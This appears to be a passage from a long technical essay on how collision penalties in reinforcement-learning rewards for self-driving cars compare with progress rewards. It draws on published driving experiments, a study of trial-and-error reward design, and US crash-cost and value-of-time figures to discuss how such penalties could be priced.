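An operator who looked only at the collision weight would miss other terms that also do much to prevent crashes. One is a penalty of 0.1 for every step in which the car would reach the car ahead within three seconds at the current closing speed. Ten such steps cancel the reward for reaching the goal, and 39 of them, which take less than four seconds, add up to the penalty for a crash at the normal driver's average speed. Switching off this penalty raised the collision rate by 1.1 percentage points, almost as much as cutting the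 base collision penalty to a tenth of its value.

Surmann and colleagues let the user set the reward weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness but keep the collision penalty fixed. The user still affects the trade indirectly. More weight on speed raises the reward for each metre of good driving, so the penalty cancels the reward from fewer metres. More weight on comfort increases the reward lost if a crash ends a drive, which a passenger changing that setting would have no reason to suspect. This happens because the comfort term includes a constant bonus of 1.2 a step, which makes longer drives more valuable.

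### Permitted and achieved crash rates

The reward permits far more crashes than most of these policies have. At 10 metres per second, the simple reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* makes driving better than parking until the car crashes on 40 per cent of its trips. In the 1,000 difficult scenes, the policy trained on it caused a collision in 0.5 per cent when the other cars were driven by the same policy. Against a standard rule-based traffic model the figure was 4.0 per cent, and against replayed traffic 21.2 per cent. (The reward penalises all collisions and these figures count only those the car caused, so the full rates may be higher.)

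The collision rate varied by a factor of about 40 across the three tests, even though the reward and the network were the same. Over 100 billion training steps, collisions with the policy's own copies stayed close to zero, while collisions with the rule-based traffic showed no steady decline. The gap between the two was wider for the policy trained on the complex reward, despite its larger collision penalty. Putting the rule-based planner in front of the simple-reward policy cut collisions with rule-based traffic from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, with no change to the reward.

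The car-following policy of Chen and colleagues succeeded in 99 per cent of tests in which there was room to avoid a collision, compared with 36.77 per cent for a conventional system of cruise control and emergency braking. The tests were strict, counting any gap of less than 2 metres as a collision. Yet the policy's reward would give a positive return to a car that crashed halfway through every episode.

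Two of the CARLA policies allow rougher comparisons. The attempts by Surmann and colleagues covered an average of 57 per cent of the route, on routes of 300 to 800 metres. A collision ends an attempt, so the car drove at least about 170 metres per collision, while the break-even distance is 5 to 14 metres. The largest training run by Jaeger and colleagues produced a policy that completed an average of 82 per cent of each route and had a driving score of 64, so infractions removed about 22 per cent of its score. If every infraction was a collision that multiplied the score by 0.6, the car had a little over one collision for every two routes, or one every 1.5 to 3 km, which is about 150 times the break-even distance.

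GIGAFLOW has the widest gap between the break-even distance and the distance driven between incidents. According to Sisask, its cars drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* gives the interval as 17.5 years of continuous driving, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for drivers in the United States. If GIGAFLOW used the highest collision weight in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* and goals 1 km apart, the break-even distance would be 4.5 km, and its cars drove several hundred thousand times that distance between incidents.

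A small crash penalty can produce such a low crash rate when avoiding a crash loses even less reward. Under the complex reward, a car five seconds from its goal can wait one second and remove all risk of a collision, or it can carry on. The reward barely penalises time, so waiting loses reward mainly because the goal reward is discounted a little more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, waiting is better whenever the chance of a collision is above 1.3 per cent. With 0.999, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. If a one-second wait always removes the danger, the car will have very few crashes, even though the penalty for a crash is only as large as the reward for a few completed trips.

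The size of the crash penalty matters more when driving safely means making less progress. If the scene ends before a waiting car can arrive, waiting loses the whole goal, and the threshold for the same car jumps to about 20 per cent. Such situations are more common in heavy traffic and around drivers who don't give way, and less common when every car has learned the same habits, as in the test that produced GIGAFLOW's 3 million km. GIGAFLOW's cars had met many driving styles in training, which should help them with unfamiliar drivers, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy also outperformed earlier systems in recorded scenes with human drivers.

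Sisask tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with public software and some changes to the training, but the resulting policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's. Using the published reward weights does not guarantee the same crash rate.

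## Why collision penalties are set low, and what raising them does

Researchers usually set collision penalties by trial and error. The teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In Knox and colleagues' account, researchers write a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy and, if the policy isn't right, change the reward and start again.

The process stops once the car drives well enough in the team's tests, and short tests are unlikely to show that the collision penalty is too low. A car that crashes once per 1,000 km has a 95 per cent chance of finishing fifty 1 km test drives without a collision. After fifty clean drives, the team would have no reason to raise the penalty, even though the car would crash about 75 times as often as a sober American teenager.

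Knox and colleagues also object that the resulting weights may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning. They suspect that once teams have settled on a reward, they usually train for longer than they did while tuning. They accept trial and error for adjusting hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and when watching the car changes the designer's understanding of what the reward should measure.

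### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how trial and error affects the resulting reward. They surveyed 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a simple simulated world.

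The world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A correct reward was easy to write. It gives 1 for every step on which the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added hints anyway. Of the participants' final rewards, 83 per cent led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent did in the harder version of the task, where they were in opposite corners.

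One participant set the reward at 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83 per cent) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards add up over time. A driving reward of +1 for progress and −1 for a crash has the same flaw, because it ignores how the rewards for progress add up.

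Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning a reward that works with one algorithm and fails with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and finished with one that was correct in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward scored about 138,000 over 5,000 training episodes, while the chosen one scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. This is a loose test, because it counts a reward as overfitted if it does badly with just one of the three algorithms.

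Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a larger computer experiment. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores each time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The experiment used a grid that is much simpler than a road and has no crashes, so these figures don't carry over directly to driving. But they give a designer reason to distrust weights borrowed from a team that used a different algorithm or discount factor.

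### Rare crashes and noisy returns

Low penalties also make learning easier, for a statistical reason. Suppose an episode ends in a crash with probability q, and the penalty is c ÷ q, so that crashes lose c per episode on average however rare they are. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the variance that crashes add to the return is

q(1 − q) × (c ÷ q)² = c²(1 − q) ÷ q ≈ c² ÷ q

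Halving the crash rate and doubling the penalty keeps the average crash loss per episode, c, the same but doubles the variance of the loss. If a fraction q of episodes include a crash, an estimate of c from N episodes has a typical error of about c ÷ √(qN). Reducing that error to a tenth of c takes 100 ÷ q episodes, which would include about 100 crashes.

If the reward is 1 per kilometre, each episode is 1 km and the target is one crash per 500,000 km, then q is 0.000002. Driving breaks even at the target when the penalty is 500,000, which makes c equal to 1. The variance of the return is then about 500,000, so its standard deviation is about 707, compared with a reward of 1 for driving the kilometre. In batches of 10,000 episodes, about 98% of batches contain no crash and have an average return of 1. Most of the others contain one crash and have an average return of −49.

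Estimating the crash loss to within 10 per cent would take 50 million km of driving. To compare two policies whose crash rates differ by 10 per cent, each would have to drive about 400 million km before the difference was twice its typical error. GIGAFLOW's cars drove a total of 1.6 billion km during training, enough for only two such comparisons, but a learning algorithm changes its policy thousands of times.

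Lowering only the collision penalty reduces the noise that crashes add to the return. With a penalty of 10 instead of 500,000, the typical deviation caused by crashes falls from 707 to 0.014, and the algorithm can learn to steer and keep up speed almost undisturbed. Clipping has a similar effect. Multiplying every reward by a small number does not help, because it shrinks the useful differences between policies along with the noise. Measuring the crash rate to within 10% still takes about 100 crashes whatever the penalty, but with a low penalty, an error in that estimate has little effect on the return.

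Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made this argument early. In their lemma, a drive has a return of −r with probability p, which represents an accident, and a return between −1 and 1 otherwise. The variance of the return R then satisfies

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

and the right-hand side is approximately pr² when r is at least 1 ÷ p. Setting r to c ÷ p gives c² ÷ p, as above.

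Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also explain why the accident penalty r has to be so large. An accident with probability p lowers the expected return by pr. If that amount is negligible, the learner may prefer a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres. They conclude that keeping the accident probability below p requires an r much larger than 1 ÷ p, and they suggest one in a billion for p. The standard way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return the policy would normally get, but they argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. A learner also has to drive about 1 ÷ p episodes, on average, before it sees an accident.

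Their condition on r is stricter than necessary when driving carefully sacrifices little return. If careful driving lowers the expected return per episode by d and the probability of an accident by p, the careful policy is better when r exceeds d ÷ p. Suppose p is one in a billion. Abandoning an overtaking manoeuvre might make d about 1, which requires an r of about a billion. Waiting a moment longer before pulling out might make d 0.001, which lowers the required r to a million. This lower threshold doesn't help a designer who wants the penalty to reflect how bad a crash really is, because the variance depends on the penalty actually used in the reward.

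Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took collision avoidance out of the learned part of their system. A neural network chooses a target speed, a position on the road and which cars to give way to. A conventional planner then looks for a path that carries out those choices without leaving the road or passing close to the predicted position of another car. The network no longer needs a huge penalty, but the system's safety now depends on the predictions. They tried the design on a stretch of road where cars merge from both sides, and describe the result as a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software.

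### A beginner that stays parked

Another argument for low penalties is that a high one can stop the car from learning early in training, when it drives very badly. With a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of 500,000, a car that crashes once per kilometre averages about −500,000 per kilometre, while a parked car gets 0. The learning algorithm may therefore settle on parking, which scores better but gives the car no experience from which to improve. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that the car may learn to remain stationary if progress has the lowest weight in the reward.

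Knox and colleagues agree that a high collision penalty can teach a beginner not to move, but they don't think this justifies a lenient reward. A penalty chosen to keep the car moving depends on how well it currently drives, and would have to rise as the car improved. The true reward defines the task, so it should stay the same whatever the car's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives competently, or training with a low collision weight and gradually raising it to the true value. In the second approach, the low weight only helps the car learn early on, and once the weight reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the designer wanted.

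Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started with a competent policy trained to imitate human drivers. Imitation may not be enough when the penalty is very large. Under a penalty of 500,000, a car that initially crashes once per 1,000 km still averages about −499 per kilometre, so parking scores much higher. The car can raise its return by driving more safely or by driving less, and driving less is easier to learn.

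Raising the penalty gradually avoids this problem if the increases keep pace with the car's skill. With a reward of 1 per kilometre, a car that crashes every 10 km can train with a penalty of up to 10 before parking becomes the better choice, and a car that crashes every 1,000 km can train with a penalty of up to 1,000. The last increases are the hardest, because checking whether the car is ready for a penalty of 500,000 takes tens of millions of kilometres of driving.

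The increases in recent work are much more modest. *MILER* starts with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raises them linearly over the first 2 per cent of training. The stated purpose is to keep the car from learning to stand still. The full penalties apply for the rest of training, which leaves the policy plenty of time to adjust.

*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) lengthens the routes over five stages of training while shifting the reward's weights from progress towards route-following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules. The car reached its goal in all 20 test drives on the longest routes, compared with 55 per cent of drives when both the stages and the changing weights were removed. The tests provide little evidence about collisions, because removing the car's obstacle sensor made no measurable difference to the results. Saleem and Kim also mention an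 earlier system, CuRLA, which adds its collision penalty partway through training.

The same schedule can also make a crash count for less relative to distance. In all but the shortest drives, Saleem and Kim's arrival bonus works out at 4 per metre of route in the first of five stages and 10.4 in the last. The collision penalty is separate from the weights that change between stages. If that penalty stays fixed, it cancels the bonus for less than half as many metres in the last stage as in the first, even though the safety weight has grown.

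Designers can also introduce the goals in the opposite order. The truck in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns first to drive without collisions, then to save energy, and finally to reach its destination.

### Changing the weights

In the experiments that vary a collision weight, the first small increases make the most difference. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) reports that in medium traffic, the collision rate was 0.1 at one of five weights and zero at the other four. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) varied the penalty from 1 to 5, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and found that larger penalties produced more cautious policies.

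The flattening is clearest in Sisask's cars, because each car receives its own random weights between 0 and 1. Cars with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but the rate stopped falling above a weight of about 0.25. At weights of 0.5 and above, leaving the road also ends the car's run, which makes the loss much larger, but the rate still did not visibly drop.

Cars with the lowest collision weights are also involved in a disproportionate share of collisions between cars. If cars met at random, 19 per cent of pairs would include at least one car with a weight below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49 per cent of collisions. Per pair, they were about four times as likely to collide as the rest. The other car's weight made little difference, so a high penalty gives a car only limited protection from low-weight cars. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a tenfold cut in the base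 penalty had only a weak effect, which fits this pattern.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that cars learned safe policies even with the collision penalty set to zero, provided they received no reward after a collision. Losing that reward already deters collisions, which is one reason raising a low penalty can have little effect.

The largest increase in the penalty was in an experiment with a robot arm that moves between pillars. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) raised the collision penalty by a factor of 50, from 0.2 to 10, and the collision rate fell from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent. The benefit varied between training runs, and only 3 of 10 produced an arm that kept more than 20 mm from the pillars. All 30 runs did so when the reward also included a term for the distance to the pillars. None of these experiments raised the penalty by anything close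 to the factor of tens of thousands or more that separates published driving rewards from a sober teenage driver.

### Weights on other terms

In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) trained a simulated car to recover from a skid on a slippery road with obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. A drive fails if the car hits something, leaves the road or spins. The reward has three weighted terms, and Lee and Kong changed one weight at a time.

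| Term | Success at low weight | Success at published weight | Success at high weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles ("safety") | 78% (0.4) | 81.8% (0.8) | 65% (1.2) |
| Progress | 59% (0.1) | 81.8% (0.2) | 73% (0.3) |
| Stability, comfort and staying near the original path | 38% (0.1) | 81.8% (0.2) | 66% (0.3) |

The success rates come from 500 test drives at the published weights and 100 at each of the others. The difference between 78 and 81.8 per cent could easily be chance. The fall to 65 per cent is too large to be explained by chance in the test drives, but Lee and Kong don't report the spread across training runs for these settings, so chance in training may account for part of it. They suggest that too high a safety weight makes the car overly cautious while it is still recovering from the skid. Halving the weight on stability and comfort lowered the success rate far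 more than any change to the safety weight, presumably because the car can't steer around obstacles until it stops skidding.

The crash penalty stayed at 50 through all of these changes. The safety term gives less than 1 per step before weighting, so on open road the crash penalty equals at least 125 steps of safety reward at a weight of 0.4, but possibly as few as 42 at a weight of 1.2. Tripling the safety weight therefore makes the penalty smaller relative to the reward for driving, and the experiment does not show what a larger crash penalty would do.

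Abouelazm and colleagues also left the collision penalty unchanged. It ranged from 25 to 50 depending on speed, compared with a reward of up to 50 for arriving, a scale they had tuned by trial and error. They added other terms to the reward and tested the car at junctions without traffic lights. At half the maximum traffic density, a car trained with reward terms for progress and traffic rules collided on 42.5 per cent of drives. Adding terms for driving style and comfort reduced that to 35.5 per cent, and adding a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles and obstacles reduced it to 19.6 per cent.

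Penalising close approaches gives the car feedback about danger at every step, so it does not learn only from crashes. It also changes the objective the car is trained on. At full density, the added penalty cut collisions from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent of drives, but the share of drives in which the car left the road rose from zero to 12.8 per cent.

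## Putting a price on a crash

Governments put money values on crashes when they decide whether a safer junction or a new vehicle rule is worth its cost. A designer can use the same values, which do not depend on the learning algorithm or on how well the car currently drives, to set a collision penalty. The values include repairs, hospital care, lost work and traffic delays, which have market prices, but most of the total is for death and pain, which have none.

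### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will spend on small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, not the price of any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* gives the example of a person who will pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people each pay that much, they spend $10 million and can expect one fewer death among them, so the VSL is $10 million.

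The calculation assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk. The Department of Transportation warns that this stops being true once the payment is a large share of someone's income. The value of a statistical life (VSL) can therefore be used to price the risk from a car that crashes about as rarely as human drivers do, but not the risk to a regular passenger in a car that crashes every kilometre.

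Most of the evidence comes from wages. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar job, workers' decision to take it implies a VSL of $10 million. Researchers have to separate the effect of danger from everything else that affects pay, and workers may misjudge the danger. Other studies look at purchases of safety equipment, but a cyclist who buys a helmet might have been willing to pay far more than the shop charged. Researchers can also survey people about any risk, but the amounts people say they would pay don't reliably rise in proportion to the risk.

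In 2013 the Department of Transportation decided to rely on wage studies alone. It found 15 that used a complete census of deaths at work, but excluded six of them, including two with implausibly high results (one was $36 million). The other nine averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The department has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page it keeps up to date, now gives $14.2 million for 2025. The $11.6 million that Knox and colleagues cited is the value for 2020. The same figure applies to everyone, whatever their age or income.

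### From deaths to injuries

Most people hurt in crashes survive, so a crash price also needs values for injuries. American police usually record injuries on a five-letter scale called KABCO: killed, incapacitating injury, non-incapacitating injury, possible injury and no injury. Medical researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (fatal), and classify each person by their worst injury.

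The police letters are a rough guide to how badly someone is hurt. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 26 per cent of those police record as uninjured are injured, and 32 per cent of those recorded as incapacitated have only a minor injury.

Regulators value each level of injury as a fraction of the VSL. FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, lists these fractions in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), and the table multiplies them by the current VSL of $14.2 million. The last two columns come from Blincoe and colleagues. Their full cost, for people in police-reported crashes, adds medical care, lost work, property damage and other economic losses.

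| Worst injury | Fraction of VSL (FMCSA) | Value at $14.2 million | Fraction of the loss from a death (Blincoe) | Full cost per person, 2019 dollars (Blincoe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 0.004 | $65,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | 0.042 | $478,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 0.183 | $2.05 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 0.304 | $3.61 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 0.525 | $6.05 million |
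| Fatal | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 | $11.26 million |

The two sets of fractions differ most for serious injuries, which account for about a fifth of the total cost of US crashes. Blincoe and colleagues started from doctors' ratings that are about 40 years old and rescaled them using recent data on how hospital patients recovered. This rescaling gives their higher fraction for serious injuries better support, at least for people admitted to hospital.

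Analysts also differ on how to value several injuries to one person. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the same fractions as FMCSA but recommends adding up the values of all the person's injuries, whereas a cost based on the worst injury leaves out the others.

### The cost of an average crash

Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 14.2 million crashes happened on US roads in 2019, killing 36,500 people and injuring 4.5 million. The economic cost was $340 billion. The comprehensive cost, which adds a value for death, pain and lost quality of life, was $1.37 trillion. More than half of the crashes never reached police records, including about 60 per cent of those that only damaged property and 32 per cent of those that injured someone.

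Dividing their totals by the number of crashes gives the averages below, in 2019 dollars.

| Crashes counted | Number | Economic cost per crash | Comprehensive cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.2 million | $23,900 | $96,200 |
| Police-reported | 6.6 million | $41,500 | $178,300 |
| Unreported | 7.5 million | $8,300 | $23,700 |
| Damage only, reported or not | 10.9 million | $9,300 | $9,300 |

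Leaving out unreported crashes raises the average comprehensive cost per crash by 85 per cent. Uncertainty about the value of a statistical life has a smaller effect. Blincoe and colleagues consider a total cost of $869 billion to $1.76 trillion feasible, or $61,000 to $124,000 per crash.

Most simulators count any contact as a collision, so $178,300 is usually too high for them. Even $96,200 may be too high, because the study leaves out car parks, where many of the mildest crashes happen.

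These prices are also several years old. The VSL has risen by 30 per cent since 2019, and if the economic costs rose at the same rate, the average would now be about $125,000 for all crashes and $232,000 for police-reported ones. Newer guidance from the Department of Transportation (2024) gives a similar result. In 2023 dollars, it values a damage-only crash at $9,500, an injury crash at $329,500 and a fatal crash at $14.8 million, which works out to an average of about $191,000 for the 2019 mix of police-reported crashes.

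All these figures are per crash. Crashes in 2019 damaged 22.9 million vehicles, so the comprehensive cost was about $59,800 per damaged vehicle. This is the figure to combine with a rate of crash involvements per vehicle-kilometre. If a simulator charges both cars in a collision $96,200 each, the penalties add up to twice the cost of the crash. Charging each car the full amount can still be right for training, because if either car could have prevented the crash alone, driving it more carefully would have saved the full cost.

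An average also hides how much crashes vary in cost. About 77 per cent only damage property, and these cost $9,300 on average. Fatal crashes are about 0.24 per cent of the total, but deaths account for 30 per cent of the comprehensive cost. A flat penalty of $96,200 is therefore about ten times the average cost of a damage-only crash and less than a hundredth of the cost of a fatal one.

### A penalty that depends on severity

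A more accurate penalty uses what the simulator knows about the impact:

penalty = sum over injury levels of (chance of that level, given the impact speed and who is hit) × (cost of that level)

The sum includes a no-injury level, where the only costs are damage and delay. If a collision endangers several people, the designer calculates the injury costs for each person but counts the damage once.

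Planners already use a similar calculation before a collision happens. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected severity, which combines the probability of each possible collision with how bad it would be. In its method, severity depends on both vehicles' speeds, the angle between them and which parts touch, so a front-to-side collision can count for more than a front-to-rear one. A reward needs only the severity part, because the simulator applies the penalty after the collision has happened.

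**A bumper contact.** Suppose two cars touch at 5 km/h and nobody reports it. Blincoe and colleagues put the average cost of an unreported damage-only crash at $2,724 per vehicle, including $1,550 for property damage, $523 for insurance administration and $473 for congestion. For two vehicles, that is $5,448. Assume, for illustration, that there is also a 2 per cent chance that one person has a minor injury. This adds 2 per cent of about $49,500 (the cost of the injury excluding vehicle damage and congestion), or $990, which brings the penalty to about $6,400.

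The chances in this table for a pedestrian at 50 km/h are also illustrative, and a designer would need to replace them with estimates from crash data. The costs come from Blincoe and colleagues.

| Worst injury | Assumed chance | Cost | Contribution to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 30% | $65,000 | $20,000 |
| Moderate | 25% | $478,000 | $120,000 |
| Serious | 25% | $2.05 million | $513,000 |
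| Severe | 6% | $3.61 million | $217,000 |
| Critical | 4% | $6.05 million | $242,000 |
| Fatal | 10% | $11.26 million | $1,126,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $2.24 million |

Half of the penalty comes from the 10 per cent chance of death. If that chance were 5 per cent and the chances of the other outcomes were scaled in proportion, the penalty would be $1.7 million. At 25 per cent, it would be $3.7 million. The penalty is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, but even the lowest figure is more than 250 times the penalty for the bumper contact.

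Charging the expected cost of a collision, instead of the cost of a randomly drawn injury, also makes learning easier. With a random draw, the penalty for this impact would have the same average but a standard deviation of $3.3 million. Using the average removes that noise without changing the expected return, so the best policy stays the same. Uncertainty about whether a collision will happen still adds noise.

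### Flat penalties and speed squared

Under a flat penalty, a car would choose a 1 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h over a 2 per cent chance of touching a bumper, because the expected penalty is half as large. CIRL's reward has this flaw, since it subtracts 100 for hitting either a vehicle or a pedestrian. With the severity-dependent penalty, the expected penalty is about $22,400 for the risk to the pedestrian and about $130 for the risk to the bumper.

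A penalty proportional to the square of the speed does better, and it matches how kinetic energy grows. Tolksdorf and colleagues use a kinetic-energy model in their example. Such a penalty grows by a factor of 100 from 5 to 50 km/h. If the designer sets it at $6,400 for the bumper contact, it reaches $640,000 at 50 km/h, still less than a third of the pedestrian figure. It ignores what the car hits, so it would also be $640,000 for an empty cardboard box. The LeTS-Drive penalty grows by a factor of only about 80 over the same range because it adds a constant to the squared speed.

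A designer could instead set the squared penalty at $2.24 million for hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The penalty would then pass $11.26 million, the cost of a certain death, at about 112 km/h and keep rising, even though a pedestrian can't suffer anything worse than death. The severity-dependent penalty levels off at $11.26 million because the probabilities of the injury levels can't add up to more than 1.

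The cost of a crash also depends on the striking vehicle. FMCSA estimates that a large-truck crash without injuries costs an average of $49,398 in 2023 dollars, about five times the Department of Transportation figure for damage-only crashes in general. For injury crashes, the two figures are almost the same. A designer who adapts a penalty from cars to trucks would therefore need to raise the damage term most.

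### Counting the same loss twice

A reward with several terms in dollars can easily include the same loss twice. As one of their checks for faulty rewards, Knox and colleagues look for redundant attributes, meaning terms that measure the same outcome, and they advise removing the overlap.

Repair costs are a likely case of double counting. Suppose the collision term includes the cost of repairing the car, and a separate term for vehicle wear depends on the car's actual condition. The dented bumper is then counted twice, which raises the $6,400 penalty to about $8,000. The same mistake would hardly change the total for the pedestrian impact.

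The effect is different if the operator charges wear at a fixed rate per kilometre, calculated from all its workshop bills, including those for crashes. The price of one more crash then stays the same, but the net reward per kilometre falls, so the break-even distance rises. Counting crash repairs twice makes sending the car out look less worthwhile, but doesn't make the car drive more carefully.

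Insurance can also lead to double counting. The Department of Transportation recommends an operating cost of $0.56 a mile for cars, which covers fuel, maintenance, tyres and depreciation but not insurance. Its figure of $1.27 a mile for trucks includes insurance premiums. A designer who adds a full collision penalty to the truck figure therefore charges for insured losses both in the cost per mile and in the crash penalty.

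Wages can also overlap with the VSL. People's willingness to pay for safety already reflects the income they would spend and the housework they would do if they lived. Blincoe and colleagues therefore reduce the VSL for 2019 from $10.9 million to $9.65 million before adding $1.61 million in economic costs, which gives the $11.26 million in the tables. Adding the economic costs to the unreduced VSL would give $12.5 million, 11 per cent too much. Their crash costs also include $36 billion nationwide for delays to other drivers, so a reward that separately penalises a crashed car for blocking traffic should leave those delays out of the collision price.

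### What the operator pays

A company could set the penalty from its insurance claims, which are easier to measure than pain or lost years of life. According to Blincoe and colleagues, private insurers pay about 54 per cent of the economic cost of crashes. Victims pay about 23 per cent, governments 9 per cent, and others, such as drivers stuck in the resulting traffic, about 14 per cent. For the average crash, the insurers' share is $12,900, while the comprehensive cost is $96,200. If the penalty were $12,900 instead of $96,200, the same reward for driving would offset more than seven times as many crashes.

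The gap is so large because three quarters of the comprehensive cost is lost quality of life, which economic losses don't include. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* advises against using economic losses to value future safety measures because they leave out people's "natural desire to live", but says they are suitable for measuring what past crashes cost a community.

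An individual operator's bill could be well above or below $12,900. The insurers' share includes payments by the victims' own insurers, which the operator may not have to cover. But a court can order an operator to pay for pain or a death, and a large award could exceed the economic cost of the crash. A penalty based on claims would depend on who was at fault and where the crash happened, even for identical injuries.

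## Putting a price on progress, and combining the two prices

With crashes priced in dollars, progress needs a price in dollars too. Progress can mean completing the trip or arriving sooner, and these have different prices. Completing the trip is worth roughly what the passenger would pay for it, which is the price to use when deciding whether the car should set out. The price for deciding how fast to drive is the value of arriving a few minutes sooner, which is usually much smaller.

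Published rewards often don't distinguish covering distance from saving time. Without discounting or a time limit, a reward of 1 per metre gives the same total for a kilometre at any speed, so it provides no incentive to save time.

### The price of an hour

The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, values an hour of a car traveller's time at $21.80 in 2024 dollars. It assumes 1.52 people per car, so an hour of a car's time is worth $33.14. One of its examples is a railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and has had seven deaths in ten years. Each year, the delays cost $403,155 and the deaths cost $9.59 million.

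USDOT sets these values as percentages of hourly income that vary with the purpose of the trip, the mode and the distance. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the current federal values as $28.20 for personal trips between cities and $37.20 for trucks and business travel. Waiting time counts double. (Caltrans lists the $21.80 under local personal travel. It may really be the average for all purposes, because the previous edition had $19.40 for local personal trips and $21.10 for the average.)

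The value of a car's time depends on how many people are in it as well as the purpose of the trip. The Department of Transportation puts average occupancy at 1.34 in the weekday rush and 1.81 at weekends, so an hour of the car's time is worth about $29 in the rush and $39 at the weekend. An empty car returning to a depot saves no passenger's time by driving faster. If it is going to collect someone, an hour of that passenger's waiting time counts as $43.60.

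*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) estimates the value of time from two field experiments in which the ride-hailing company Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times that customers saw before requesting a ride. The experiments covered 13 cities, 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions in the app. A 10 per cent longer wait reduced requests by about 0.43 per cent, and a 10 per cent higher price reduced them by about 5.9 per cent.

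Those two responses are enough to put a price on an hour of waiting. Adding 1 per cent to the wait deters as many customers as adding 0.073 per cent to the price. According to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*, the average wait was 3.08 minutes and the average price was $13.83, so avoiding 1.85 seconds of waiting was worth about one cent to customers. That comes to $19.60 an hour, close to the published average of $19.38. In 2023 dollars the published figure is about $24.40, about 16 per cent above the official average for that year.

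Time was worth 50 per cent more in rush hour than off-peak, 20 per cent more in city centres than in suburbs, and 10 per cent more on weekdays than at weekends. Each extra minute was also worth more when the wait was already long. A reward that subtracts the same amount for every time step therefore penalises long delays too little.

The experiments changed how long people waited for a car, and Goldszmidt and colleagues assume that time in the car is worth the same as time spent waiting. If the official rule that waiting time counts double applied to Lyft customers, an hour in the car would be worth only about $12. But many of these customers could answer messages or finish getting ready while they waited, and the researchers suggest that time stuck in traffic may be worth more than their estimate.

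### Half a route is not half a trip

Knox and colleagues found a problem with rewarding a car for the share of its route it completes. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another reaches the destination on half its trips and never starts the rest. Both complete half the distance on average, so both get the same average reward for progress. But Knox and colleagues would much rather use a service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway to work.

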